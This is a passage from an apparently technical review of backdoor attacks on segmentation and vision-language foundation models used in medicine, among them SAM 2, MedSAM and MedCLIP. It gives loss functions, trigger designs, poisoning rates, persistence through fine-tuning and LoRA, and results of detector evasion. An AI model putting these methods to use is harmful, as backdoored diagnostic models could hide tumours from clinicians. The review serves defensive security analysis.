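The first term pulls the features of every triggered frame towards those of the target image. The second keeps the features of clean frames close to those an encoder without the backdoor would produce. The weight $\lambda_1$ balances the two terms, and changing it made little difference to the results.

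Suppose the encoder described each frame with only two numbers. A clean frame has the features (3, 1), and the target image has (0, 5). Before training, adding a small patch hardly changes the frame's features, so the first term is about $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. Training reduces this term by moving the triggered frame's features to (0, 5), while the second term keeps the clean frame's features at (3, 1). After this stage, adding a patch of a few pixels to the frame gives the decoder the target image's features instead of the frame's own.

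The second stage freezes the encoder and trains only the mask decoder. For a frame $x$ and a prompt $p$, the predicted mask is $\hat{m} = \tilde{D}(\tilde{E}(x), P(p))$, where $P$ is the unchanged prompt encoder. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{triggered},\ p} \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(\hat{m}, y^t) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dice}}(\hat{m}, y^t)\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{clean},\ p} \lVert \tilde{D}(\tilde{E}(x), P(p)) - D(\tilde{E}(x), P(p)) \rVert^2$$

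The bracketed expression measures how far the prediction is from the attacker's mask $y^t$, using binary cross-entropy for each pixel and one minus a Dice score for the whole mask. Averaging it over point, box and mask prompts trains the decoder to produce the same false mask for all of them. The last term trains the decoder to match a decoder without the backdoor on clean frames.

BadVSFM is practical for someone who can already fine-tune SAM 2. It took 167 minutes on Zhang and colleagues' server, compared with 98 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the attacker must choose the losses and train the parts of the model in order, which someone who only contributes data can't do.

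### Results by type of prompt

The table gives the results on DAVIS with the same corner patch and 5% of the frames poisoned. Each cell lists the ASR first, then the mean IoU on clean frames.

| Model | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 2.1%; 0.642 | 0%; 0.902 | 0%; 0.909 |
| Standard attack | 3.5%; 0.548 | 0%; 0.845 | 0%; 0.891 |
| BadVSFM, encoder stage only | 94.4%; 0.389 | 94.5%; 0.726 | 39.5%; 0.865 |
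| BadVSFM, decoder stage only | 3.9%; 0.512 | 0%; 0.784 | 0%; 0.847 |
| BadVSFM, both stages | 93.0%; 0.556 | 92.2%; 0.852 | 48.3%; 0.895 |

Training the decoder alone achieved almost nothing. This fits the idea that the encoder has to separate triggered frames from clean ones before the decoder can treat them differently.

Training the encoder alone led to an empty mask on 94% of frames with point or box prompts, even though that stage doesn't use the attacker's mask. This is probably because the decoder receives the features of a different picture and detects no object where the user pointed. The second stage then mostly restores performance on clean frames. An empty mask is therefore an easy target, since the attacker only has to keep the model from detecting the object.

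Controlling what the model draws is much harder. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make it draw a circle in the middle of the frame, the average IoU between the prediction and the circle was 0.42 with point prompts, 0.38 with boxes and 0.15 with masks. Two shapes of equal size with an IoU of 0.42 share about 59% of their area. Some of that overlap may not come from the backdoor, because objects in videos are often near the middle.

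A radiologist who draws a box around a tumour and gets an empty mask will probably notice and try again, or draw the outline by hand. An empty mask is more dangerous when another program supplies the boxes and nobody checks each result. A plausible outline of the wrong size could deceive a radiologist too, but none of the BadVSFM tests used a target like that.

Mask prompts, which supply the correct outline in the first frame, gave the most protection. With them, the backdoor emptied the predicted mask in only about half of the frames. MedSAM, however, takes box prompts, which didn't help much. The attacker can also weaken the protection from mask prompts by poisoning more of their own training data. Poisoning 15% of the frames raised the ASR with mask prompts to 74%, with no measurable further loss on clean frames.

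### Triggers and scans

The encoder stage changes the features of the whole frame, so the trigger's position hardly matters. With point prompts, the attack success rate stayed between 93% and 95% wherever the patch was. This would help an attacker who can only place a mark at the edge of a scan, far from the organ of interest. The Influencer Backdoor Attack, by contrast, needed a special training method to work when the trigger was far from its target.

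The kind of trigger matters more. A faint textured square did best, with an attack success rate of 95% for point prompts and 66% for mask prompts. FIBA's trigger did worst, with 65% for points, 52% for boxes and 26% for masks, though it is nearly invisible and would be the hardest for hospital staff to notice. A visible patch in the corner of a scan is easy for them to spot.

Halving the patch's size lowered the attack success rate from 92% to 76% with point prompts. Software that resizes scans before analysis could have a similar effect if the attacker hasn't prepared for it.

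Zhang and colleagues also tried a leaf, a traffic cone and a baseball as triggers, with an ASR of 91% to 94% for point prompts. They edited these objects into the frames rather than filming real ones.

All of these tests put the trigger in every frame. Someone who edits a scan's files could do that, but a marker taped to a patient's skin would appear in only a few slices. SAM 2's memory of the other slices might then help it keep tracking the tumour, but the published tests don't cover this case.

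### How much clean performance did the model lose?

Zhang and colleagues write that BadVSFM largely preserves performance on clean frames. This is fair relative to the standard attack, which had a slightly lower mean IoU for every type of prompt. But BadVSFM performed considerably worse than the model trained on clean data. With point prompts, the mean IoU fell 13%, from 0.642 to 0.556. A combined score that also covers contour accuracy fell from 0.526 to 0.377, which suggests that the edges of the masks suffered most.

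The drop in mean IoU depended on the type of prompt and the dataset. It was only 0.014 with mask prompts on DAVIS. On LVOS, a dataset of longer videos, mean IoU fell from 0.610 to 0.575 with point prompts and rose very slightly with mask prompts.

The standard attack greatly reduced the model's accuracy without installing a backdoor, perhaps because a network that can't recognise the trigger compromises between the correct masks and the empty ones. That doesn't explain why BadVSFM also reduced accuracy, since its network does recognise the trigger. Moving some frames to a distant set of features probably disturbs how the encoder handles the other frames, even though the loss function includes a term meant to prevent this.

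A hospital might notice a drop like the one for point prompts by running the public, original SAM 2 on the same images and comparing the results. The comparison would be less useful if the attacker had adapted the backdoored model to medical images, because that model could easily outperform the original SAM 2 and still be worse than one adapted without a backdoor.

### Medical models tested on ordinary video

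Zhang and colleagues applied BadVSFM to four models related to SAM 2, two of them medical. With mask prompts on DAVIS, the corner patch made MedSAM2 return empty masks for 59% of frames, compared with 48% for SAM 2. The faint square made BioSAM2 return empty masks for 89% of frames, compared with 66% for SAM 2. In these tests, neither medical model was harder to attack than SAM 2.

Zhang and colleagues used DAVIS and LVOS, which contain ordinary scenes rather than medical scans, both to plant the backdoors and to test them. They didn't measure whether MedSAM2 and BioSAM2 could still segment organs afterwards, or whether the trigger would have worked on a CT slice. The results show that adapting SAM 2 to medicine doesn't by itself make the architecture resistant to the attack, but the study didn't demonstrate a false outline on a patient's scan.

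BadVSFM also withstood the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried, including fine-tuning on clean data.

### BADSEG-SAM

In *Poisoning the Pixels*, the other team led by a Zhang, which developed BADSEG for street scenes, reports that poisoned data can work on SAM after all. SAM's masks carry no class labels, so an attacker can't make it label a car as road. The team therefore dropped the step that picks pairs of classes. The adapted version, BADSEG-SAM, still uses a stand-in model to search for an effective trigger, and then alters the masks in the training data directly.

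They tested it on LabPics, a set of 2,187 photographs that mostly show materials in transparent laboratory vessels. The attack had three possible targets:

| Target | What the trigger should do | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change the shape, position or extent of the mask | 0.913 |
| Erasure | Make the mask vanish | 0.908 |
| Injection | Produce a mask where there is no object | 0.917 |

Distortion would be the most useful of these attacks against a radiologist, and BADSEG-SAM seems to achieve it far more successfully than BadVSFM produced its circle. But the attack success rate is the share of affected pixels that end up as the attacker wanted. If the distorted mask overlaps heavily with the correct one, and the overlapping pixels count, a model without a backdoor would also score well.

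On the face of it, BADSEG-SAM's 91% for erasure also contradicts the standard attack's 0% to 3.5% in the video study. The model that BADSEG-SAM attacked was itself a small version of SAM 2. However, the experiments differ in almost every other respect:

| | Standard attack in the video study | BADSEG-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Video, with the prompted object followed from frame to frame | Single photographs |
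| Trigger | A fixed patch in the corner | A pattern chosen by a search |
| Success | The share of frames with a completely empty mask | The share of affected pixels with the attacker's value |
| Prompts | Points, boxes and masks, each tested separately | Not stated |
| Share of data poisoned | 5% | Not stated for SAM |
| Clean performance | Reported | No figures for SAM |

The definition of success could account for much of the gap, because the pixel count includes partial erasure and the empty-frame count doesn't. The standard attack may have shrunk some masks without emptying them, and its ASR would not show this.

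The trigger's position could matter as well. When BADSEG searched for the best way to make a model label cars as road, it put the trigger in the middle of the car. If it did the same in the photographs, the trigger was exactly where the user's prompt directed the model, an advantage that a patch in the corner lacks.

The missing figures for clean performance are the most serious gap, because a damaged model that returned empty masks for every image would also have a perfect ASR for erasure. Zhang and colleagues write that the attack preserves SAM's usefulness, which may well be true, but they give no numbers to support it.

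A fair test would train one model on both kinds of poisoned data, use the same prompts and report both definitions of success. If BADSEG-SAM's result holds up with box prompts, people who contribute images to a public dataset could backdoor a promptable model. If it doesn't, the threat to hospitals comes mainly from those who publish or adapt the weights.

### StealthMark: a backdoor trigger on medical images

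The most direct evidence on medical images comes from StealthMark (January 2026), a watermark that lets the owner of a medical segmentation model prove that somebody has copied it. The watermark is a backdoor designed to do no harm. The owner trains the model to react to a secret trigger, and can later send images containing the trigger to a suspect model and check for the reaction.

The trigger leaves the final mask alone. A segmentation model first gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the object, and then marks the pixels whose probability is above a threshold. Yu and colleagues train the model to raise the probabilities in the background slightly when the trigger is present. If $B$ is the set of background pixels and $q_j$ the probability for pixel $j$, they add this term to the loss for triggered images:

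$$\frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{j \in B} (q_j - \delta)^2$$

In the main experiments, $\delta$ was 0.05. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a background pixel whose probability rises from nearly 0 to 0.05 remains background, so the mask doesn't change. Another version lowers the probabilities inside the object from nearly 1 to about 0.85, still above the threshold. A simple classifier then detects the trigger from the pattern of probabilities, and a further step turns the signal into a QR code that identifies the owner.

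Yu and colleagues tested five models, including SAM and MedSAM, on heart MRI, heart ultrasound, retinal photographs and colonoscopy images. They tried four kinds of trigger on each dataset, and SAM's attack success rate was above 95% in 14 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were black edges on retinal images (86%) and on colonoscopy images (77%). MedSAM's results were almost the same.

Guessing would probably score about 50% on this measure, because half of the test images carried a trigger. When Yu and colleagues made the change in probability too small to detect, the ASR on heart ultrasound fell to 51%. An ASR of 77% for black edges is therefore only moderately good. Colonoscopy images often have black edges anyway, and the watermark in SAM falsely reacted to 43% of the clean ones. With patches or text as the trigger, it falsely reacted to fewer than 1%.

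The main claim is that SAM loses less than 1% of its Dice score. This holds for the heart MRI, ultrasound and colonoscopy images, where Dice stayed within about half a percentage point of the clean model's or improved. On the retinal images, where SAM was already weakest, Dice fell from 0.607 to between 0.584 and 0.594 with three of the four triggers, a relative loss of 2% to 4%.

StealthMark shows that SAM and MedSAM can learn to change their output when a medical image contains a small artificial mark. In one test on colonoscopy images, a patch 4 pixels wide on an image 256 pixels wide was enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%. The model's owner fully controlled the training and put triggers in half of the images, so the result applies to an attacker who publishes a model, not to one who contributes a few scans. An attacker would also have to push the probabilities across the segmentation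 threshold even when the prompt and the anatomy indicate otherwise.

Yu and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared StealthMark with conventional backdoors that swap object and background pixels in the mask. With a patch as the trigger, the conventional backdoor cut SAM's Dice on colonoscopy images from 0.905 to 0.551 but barely changed it on heart MRI. They attribute such losses to natural artefacts that trigger the backdoor on clean images. If the score also covers the triggered half of the test images, part of the loss could be the backdoor working as intended. They don't report how often the conventional backdoors produced the false mask when triggered, which is the figure a hospital would most want to know.

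## Does the backdoor survive when a hospital fine-tunes the model?

Fine-tuning on clean images does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored SAM 2 on clean video, the backdoor became slightly more effective with point and box prompts. A hospital that keeps the image encoder and trains a new mask decoder will probably still have a model that fails on triggered images, though the attacker can no longer choose the exact mask. The effect of fine-tuning a backdoored SAM on a new type of scan is largely inferred, because the main experiments used ordinary video or classifiers.

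### Why clean images barely change a backdoor

Take one weight $w$ that passes a feature on to the next layer of the network. Let $a$ be the feature's activation, meaning how strongly it responds to the image, and let $\delta$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the signal that reaches the next layer. The gradient for the weight is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \delta\, a$$

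Suppose a backdoored encoder has a feature that responds to the attacker's patch, with an activation of 0.9 on triggered images and 0.001 on clean ones. For the same backpropagated error $\delta$, a clean image produces a gradient 900 times smaller than a triggered image does. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore mostly changes the weights used to segment organs and leaves the response to the patch nearly unchanged. The clean data also contain no triggered images with correct masks, so the backdoor's errors never add to the loss.

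This account is simplified, and it depends on the training method. AdamW, the optimiser Zhang and colleagues used to train their models, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a tiny gradient can still produce a sizeable step if it keeps pointing the same way. Only an activation of exactly zero fully protects a weight. The response to the patch also passes through weights that ordinary images use, so changes to those weights may disrupt it by accident. But clean images don't specifically train the network to ignore the patch.

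Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, is too slow to help much in removing the backdoor. With the learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used, $10^{-5}$, and a decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by about a millionth. After 10,000 steps, the weight is about 1% smaller.

Fine-tuning is much more likely to remove the backdoor if the hospital's own images happen to contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a mark left by one type of scanner, and the hospital uses that type. The hospital's training set then includes triggered images with correct masks, which train the model against the backdoor. Triggers that nobody has to place by hand are otherwise the most worrying kind, but backdoors that use them may be the easiest to remove this way. Fine-tuning won't work if the hospital drafts its training masks with the backdoored model and misses the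 errors.

### BadVSFM after clean fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence against BadVSFM, their attack that trains SAM 2's encoder and decoder in turn. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean DAVIS frames for ten epochs (passes through the data). Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR), which here is the share of triggered frames for which the model predicts an empty mask, followed by the mean IoU on clean frames.

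| Share of the dataset used for fine-tuning | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0%; 0.556 | 92.2%; 0.852 | 48.3%; 0.895 |
| 1% | 97.4%; 0.655 | 90.8%; 0.860 | 49.3%; 0.891 |
| 5% | 97.9%; 0.778 | 98.3%; 0.810 | 44.4%; 0.886 |
| 10% | 97.8%; 0.784 | 98.4%; 0.804 | 44.1%; 0.885 |

With 10% of the data, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by about five percentage points for point prompts and six for box prompts. It fell by four percentage points for mask prompts, although Zhang and colleagues describe all three results as increases.

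General damage from fine-tuning, which could make the model return more empty masks with or without the trigger, can't explain much of the ASR result. An empty mask has an IoU of zero when the object is visible, so with a mean IoU of 0.784, at most about 22% of the clean frames had empty masks, compared with 98% of the triggered frames.

With point prompts, the mean IoU on clean frames rose from 0.556 to 0.784 after fine-tuning, well above the 0.642 of the reference model that Zhang and colleagues had trained without a backdoor. A hospital that measured only this could easily conclude that fine-tuning had worked. With box prompts, however, the mean IoU fell, and a combined score that also covers contour accuracy dropped from 0.586 to 0.485.

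The test was also fairly easy for the backdoor to survive. The fine-tuning frames came from the dataset the attacker had used, so the model had no new kind of image to learn. There were about 1,000 frames at most, and Zhang and colleagues don't state which weights they updated. A hospital that adapts a model to its own scans might use far more images, and they would differ far more from the attacker's.

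Another measurement from the same study fits less well with the simple account that gradients from clean images leave the trigger's features alone. If they did, the encoder's gradients for clean and triggered frames would be roughly at right angles, with a cosine near 0. For BadVSFM, the average cosine was −0.21, and the two gradients pointed in opposing directions for 95% of the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues don't state which mask they used to compute the gradients on triggered frames, and the implications for fine-tuning again depend on it. If they used the attacker's mask, a training step that improves the model on clean frames should weaken the backdoor, unless the clean gradients were too small to matter. If they used the correct mask, the same step would make the correct mask less likely on triggered frames, which would be consistent with the higher ASR. In either case, there is better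 evidence that the backdoor survives fine-tuning than there is for why it survives.

### Freezing the encoder or adding adapters

Hospitals and their suppliers often leave most of a foundation model's weights unchanged, because training all of them takes more memory and usually more data. They can freeze the image encoder and train only a different mask decoder, as Li and colleagues did for RobustMedSAM.

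Another option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, which are the only parts that training changes:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 trains only 16,384, or 1.6% as many. For an incoming signal $z$, the layer's output is $Wz + BAz$. $W$ stays exactly as the attacker left it. $BAz$ could in principle cancel the backdoor's effect on triggered images, but training on clean images doesn't optimize it for that.

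The table compares the options. The last column is reasoning from how the methods work, not a set of measurements.

| Method | What the hospital trains | What stays as the attacker left it | Likely effect on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All or nearly all weights | Nothing for certain, but possibly little changes in the response to the trigger | The backdoor may survive, and heavy training may disrupt it |
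| New decoder on a frozen encoder | The mask decoder | The whole encoder | The features are still wrong, but the attacker doesn't control the mask |
| LoRA or similar adapters | Small added matrices | All the original weights, if the hospital keeps the decoder | The backdoor probably survives largely intact |

LoRA probably preserves a backdoor at least as well as full fine-tuning, because it can change the model less. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two. An adapter from an untrusted source can also add its own backdoor.

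### BadEncoder: inheriting a backdoor through features

The clearest evidence on frozen encoders comes from image classification. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers an attacker who tampers with an encoder and publishes it. A user then trains a new classifier on the encoder's features, using their own clean data. The attacker never sees that data or the classifier.

The attacker needs a reference image $x^*$ of the class that triggered images should end up in, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. The attacker also needs a collection of unlabelled images. With $E$, $\tilde{E}$ and $T(x)$ as before, and $s$ for the cosine similarity between two sets of features, the loss for one reference image is

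$$\mathcal{L} = -\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, s\big(\tilde{E}(T(x)), \tilde{E}(x^*)\big) - \lambda_1\, s\big(\tilde{E}(x^*), E(x^*)\big) - \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, s\big(\tilde{E}(x), E(x)\big)$$

The first term makes the encoder's output for every triggered image resemble its output for the reference image. The second keeps the reference image's features close to the original ones, so that a new classifier is likely to recognise it correctly. The third does the same for clean images in general. BadVSFM's encoder stage works in much the same way.

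The backdoor then passes to any classifier $C$ that the user trains on these features. Since the features of a triggered image are close to those of the reference image,

$$C(\tilde{E}(T(x))) \approx C(\tilde{E}(x^*))$$

If the new classifier labels the reference image as a truck, it will also label a triggered photograph of a dog as a truck. This happens even if the user's training data is clean, because the fault is in the features the classifier receives.

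Jia and colleagues tested six combinations of an encoder and a new task, and 95.0% to 99.7% of triggered images received the attacker's label. In most cases, accuracy on clean images stayed within one percentage point of what a classifier achieved with an untampered encoder. When the attacker's unlabelled images were photographs of food, which didn't resemble the encoder's original training data, the attack success rate (ASR) was still between 85% and 98%.

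However, the trigger was a large white square, 10 by 10 pixels, that covered about a tenth of each 32 by 32 image. The encoder also stayed frozen while the new classifier trained, so these results don't show whether the backdoor would survive full fine-tuning.

How the new classifier treats the reference image turns out to be crucial. Jia and colleagues tried three different photographs of trucks:

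| Reference image | ASR |
|---|---|
| First truck | 99.73% |
| Second truck | 11.64% |
| Third truck | 0.23% |
| All three together | 99.24% |

A classifier on a clean encoder labelled 10.4% of triggered images as trucks, about the share of real trucks in a ten-class test. With the third photograph, even real trucks were almost never labelled as trucks once they carried the trigger. Most likely, the trigger still moved all the images to one place in the feature space, but the new classifier gave that place a different label. The attacker can guard against this by using several reference images, because the classifier needs to label only one of them correctly for the attack to work.

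### What happens if the hospital replaces the mask decoder?

The same reasoning applies to a segmentation model whose encoder maps every triggered image to the features of a target image $x^*$. If $D_{\text{new}}$ is the hospital's new mask decoder, its mask for a triggered scan and a prompt $p$ is

$$\hat{m} = D_{\text{new}}\big(\tilde{E}(T(x)), P(p)\big) \approx D_{\text{new}}\big(\tilde{E}(x^*), P(p)\big)$$

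This is the mask that the hospital's decoder would draw if the radiologist had put the same box on the target image. The decoder no longer receives information about the patient's anatomy, so the mask will probably be wrong. But its shape depends on what the target image shows inside the box and on what the hospital trained the decoder to outline, so an attacker who had planned a specific false shape can no longer control it.

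The attacker could still influence the result by choosing the target image. If the target is a scan of a healthy liver, a box around a patient's tumour would fall on healthy tissue there, and the new decoder might well return an empty mask. It might also outline a blood vessel or some other edge inside the box. Making the model miss a tumour is therefore a more realistic aim than making the tumour look 20% smaller.

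Only indirect evidence suggests that the backdoor would survive if a hospital trained a new decoder on the tampered encoder. BadVSFM's encoder stage alone was enough to empty most masks with point or box prompts, but that test used SAM 2's existing decoder, not a new one trained for a different task. However, the tampered encoder's features on clean images stay close to those of the original encoder, so a new decoder would learn from much the same features with either one.

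The design of the new decoder could also weaken the attack. Some segmentation decoders use features from several layers of the encoder to recover fine detail. BadVSFM's loss applies only to the encoder's final features. A decoder that also receives features from earlier layers might still get enough information about the real scan to find the organ.

### BadBone: a backdoor that expects to be adapted

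The attacks above depend on the backdoor surviving when the user adapts the model. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead makes that adaptation part of the attack. Its backdoor is meant to stay inactive until the user has adapted the model, and even then it needs the trigger to activate.

The adaptation method is visual prompt learning. The user trains a border of coloured pixels, called the prompt, and adds it to every image, while the network stays frozen. This prompt is different from the clicks and boxes that a user gives SAM. For example, if a network sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and the user wants ten new ones, the user assigns ten of the network's outputs to the new classes and adjusts the border until the network gives the right outputs.

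To prepare for this, the attacker alternates between two steps. In the first, the attacker imitates the user by freezing the network and training a border on similar data. In the second, the attacker holds that border fixed and trains the network with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}$$

The first part trains the network to give the attacker's label when both the border and the trigger are present. The second preserves accuracy on clean images with the border, and the third preserves the network's original ability to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. Two rounds were enough. The user later trains a new border, which the attacker never sees.

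Yang and colleagues tested three networks on everyday objects, house numbers and satellite images. After the user adapted the networks, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 97% to 99%. The backdoored networks were also much better at the user's task than clean ones, so a user who tried both and kept the better one would choose the backdoored network. On the everyday objects, a backdoored ResNet50 (a standard image classifier) was 91% accurate, compared with 52% for the clean version, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures.

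Yang and colleagues checked that the trigger does nothing by itself by putting it on ImageNet pictures without any border. The backdoored network gave the target label 0.10% of the time, the same as an untampered network and about what chance would give with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The main tests used a different task, so this isn't a simple before-and-after comparison.

The published results may also repeat the clean network's scores by mistake. With the trigger, the backdoored and clean ResNet50s both got exactly 24.16% of the pictures wrong. But the backdoored one got about 28% of ImageNet pictures wrong without a trigger, and it's hard to see why adding the trigger, a white square, would make it more accurate. The claim that the backdoor stays dormant is plausible, given how the attack works, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

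### Could a scanner catch BadBone?

Yang and colleagues ran three detectors on six networks backdoored with BadBone. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that forces the network to give a particular label. It flags networks that score above 2, and all six scored between 1.03 and 1.45. ABS looks for individual neurons with too much influence over the answer, and it also flagged none of the six. MNTD uses 50 classifiers trained to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. For a network called BiT, 98% of them flagged one backdoored version and 100% flagged the other, but no more than 40% flagged any of the other four networks. If MNTD goes by majority vote, the three detectors missed the backdoor in 16 of 18 scans.

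Yang and colleagues say the three detectors missed the backdoor because it was dormant. That may be true of detectors run before a user adapts the network, but the researchers ran these with the learned border already in place. Only the trigger was missing, and Neural Cleanse is designed to find unknown triggers, so something else must have hidden the backdoor from it.

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor with NAD, a method that fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and uses it to guide further training of the original. They used ImageNet pictures as the clean images. The attack success rate on ResNet50 stayed at 99%, while accuracy on the user's task fell from 91% to 82%. This is further evidence that clean training can leave a backdoor in place, at least when the clean images come from a different task.

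Another method, CLP, prunes suspicious parts of the network, and it stopped the attack on ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50. Yang and colleagues count it as a failure because accuracy fell from 78% to 52%. But a clean ResNet18 scored only 54% on the same task, so most of the lost accuracy had come from the attacker's extra training. A hospital would probably accept that trade. A third method, D-BR, failed to remove the backdoor and left the network nearly useless.

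BadBone has two limits that matter for hospitals. It works on classifiers, and the attacker has to anticipate the user's task and how the user will assign the network's outputs to new classes. The attack still worked with a different style of border (97% ASR) and with training pictures from a similar collection (98%). When the attacker prepared with photographs of faces and the user wanted to classify everyday objects, the ASR was 79%, but the network was right only 11.5% of the time on ten classes, so nobody would keep it. A stranger who publishes a general medical model can't know whether a hospital will use it for kidneys or for the prostate, but a supplier who is helping the hospital choose a model can know that.

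### Evidence from medical images

In *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays with written descriptions. MedCLIP can classify an X-ray without further training by comparing the image's features with those of a sentence for each possible diagnosis.

The attack starts from the published model and has two parts. The first, BadDist, pushes the features of triggered X-rays away from those the original model would produce and keeps the features of clean X-rays in place. The second, BadMatch, fine-tunes the model on some X-rays that carry the trigger and a false label.

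Jin and colleagues tested two versions of MedCLIP with different types of image encoder. On X-rays of patients with and without Covid, they used a white patch that blended in with the bottom of the image. Under the full attack, both versions gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the triggered X-rays. On X-rays with and without pneumonia, a black patch in the corner had success rates of only 63% and 47%, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two classes. A faint trigger spread across the whole image, like FIBA's, was successful at least 99% of the time on both datasets.

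They also applied BadEncoder's method to MedCLIP. It reached nearly 100% with the faint trigger but only 36% to 71% with the patches. They suggest that the encoder has difficulty detecting a patch that blends into its surroundings. BadEncoder's near-perfect scores on small photographs with a conspicuous white square therefore don't reliably predict how well it would work on scans.

BadDist on its own gives some support to the argument about a replaced decoder. It changes the features of triggered X-rays without tying them to any label. On a ten-class test, accuracy stayed at about 54% for clean X-rays but fell to 21% with a patch and 13% with the faint trigger. An attacker who controls only the features can make a medical model fail on demand without choosing what answer it gives.

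The study is less useful for judging how much poisoned data the attack needs, because Jin and colleagues give the share as 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% in different places. The settings they list, which range from 5% to 20%, are probably the most reliable guide because they describe the actual runs.

Jin and colleagues' study also doesn't show whether the backdoor survives a hospital's fine-tuning, because they tested the model as the attacker had left it. They did train new classifiers on the frozen, backdoored encoder, but only to test two defences. MNTD detected tampering with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. PatchGuard, which masks suspicious features, could guarantee an accuracy of only 8.5%. Jin and colleagues don't report whether the trigger still worked through the new classifiers, which would have directly tested whether classifiers for medical images inherit the backdoor.

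None of these experiments tests whether the trigger still works after a backdoored SAM-type model is fine-tuned on a different type of medical image. BadVSFM's clean fine-tuning is the closest. Moving from CT to ultrasound, for example, would be more likely to disrupt the backdoor by accident, because the model would have to change more to learn the new images. But a solid patch looks much the same on an ultrasound image as on a CT slice, so the encoder might still recognise it. A trigger that depends on the shading typical of CT, as FIBA's does, would probably work less well on ultrasound.

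## Can a backdoor be added without retraining the whole model?

Yes, and sometimes the attacker changes very little. One team planted backdoors in medical image classifiers by training a prompt that amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Other researchers have edited stored weights, added operations to a network's architecture or flipped a few bits in a computer's memory. The main experiments used classifiers and language models, so their relevance to SAM and MedSAM is largely inferred. Attackers can do more by exploiting flaws in the software that loads models, because a malicious file can then run its own code.

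### What "inference-time backdoor" means

Inference is the use of a trained model on new images. Every trigger acts at inference, even if the attacker planted the backdoor years earlier by poisoning the training data. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "inference-time" more narrowly, for attacks that change a model's weights in memory after deployment. The timing of the change matters most to a hospital, because a test before installation can't reveal a later change.

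The table lists the routes roughly from the least access to the most.

| Route | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | Supply a small add-on, after seeing a few labelled images | The text side of an image-text model |
| Edited weights | Get the hospital to load an altered copy of a model | Some or all of the stored weights, often slightly |
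| Altered architecture | The same; to reach other users' data, also send requests to the same server | The operations that the model performs |
| Malicious file | Get the hospital to open it with flawed software | Anything that the loading program is allowed to change |
| Bits in memory | Run a program on the same machine as the model | A few bits of the weights while the model is in use |

### BAPLe: a backdoor in a learned prompt

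MedCLIP and similar image-text models match a scan with a sentence for each class. The wording of the sentence affects the result, so developers sometimes replace the hand-written words with a short series of vectors, which they train on a few labelled images. Like BadBone's border, this learned prompt is unrelated to SAM's clicks and boxes. Let $E$ be the image encoder, $F$ the text encoder, $v$ the learned prompt, $c_i$ the name of class $i$ and $s$ the cosine similarity. The model then chooses the class

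$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; s\big(E(x), F(v, c_i)\big)$$

Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, consider a hospital that sends a few labelled images to a service provider and asks for a prompt suited to its task. The provider returns a prompt with a backdoor and leaves both encoders as published.

The trigger $T(x)$ combines a small patch in the corner with faint noise $n$ across the whole image, which changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. With $f$ for the model, and $D_c$ and $D_t$ again for the clean and triggered examples, the attacker solves

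$$\min_{v,\,n} \; \lambda_c \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda_t \sum_{(x,y)\in D_t} \mathcal{L}(f(T(x)), y^t)$$

This loss has the same form as the one for ordinary data poisoning, but training can adjust only the prompt and the noise. The noise shifts the features of triggered images, and the prompt shifts the features of the class sentences, until a triggered image's features are closest to those of the sentence for the attacker's class.

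Hanif and colleagues tested four medical models, each on three datasets of chest X-rays or microscope images of tissue. They used 32 training images per class. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label, was between 90% and 100% in all twelve combinations. On Kather, a set of colon tissue images with nine classes, it was 98.7% for PLIP and 90.4% for QuiltNet. A classifier that ignored the trigger would score about 11%. FIBA's trigger, which the attacker doesn't train together with the prompt, reached only 30% and 17%.

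The best-known claim about BAPLe is that 8 poisoned images out of 288 were enough for a success rate above 90%. Hanif and colleagues call this a poisoning rate of 5%, but 8 out of 288 is 2.8%. Their test of different rates on PLIP suggests that the claim holds either way:

| Share of Kather training images poisoned | Approximate number | ASR | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 58.6% | 90.9% |
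| 2% | 6 | 71.9% | 91.3% |
| 3% | 9 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| 5% | 14 | 99.9% | 91.3% |

The attacker also needs enough clean examples. With only eight training images per class, the ASR fell to 61%.

In eleven of the twelve combinations, accuracy on clean images either rose by up to about four percentage points or fell by less than two, compared with a clean learned prompt. The exception was MedCLIP on a large chest X-ray dataset, where accuracy dropped from 58.5% to 47.2%. A hospital could notice this drop if it had a clean prompt for comparison.

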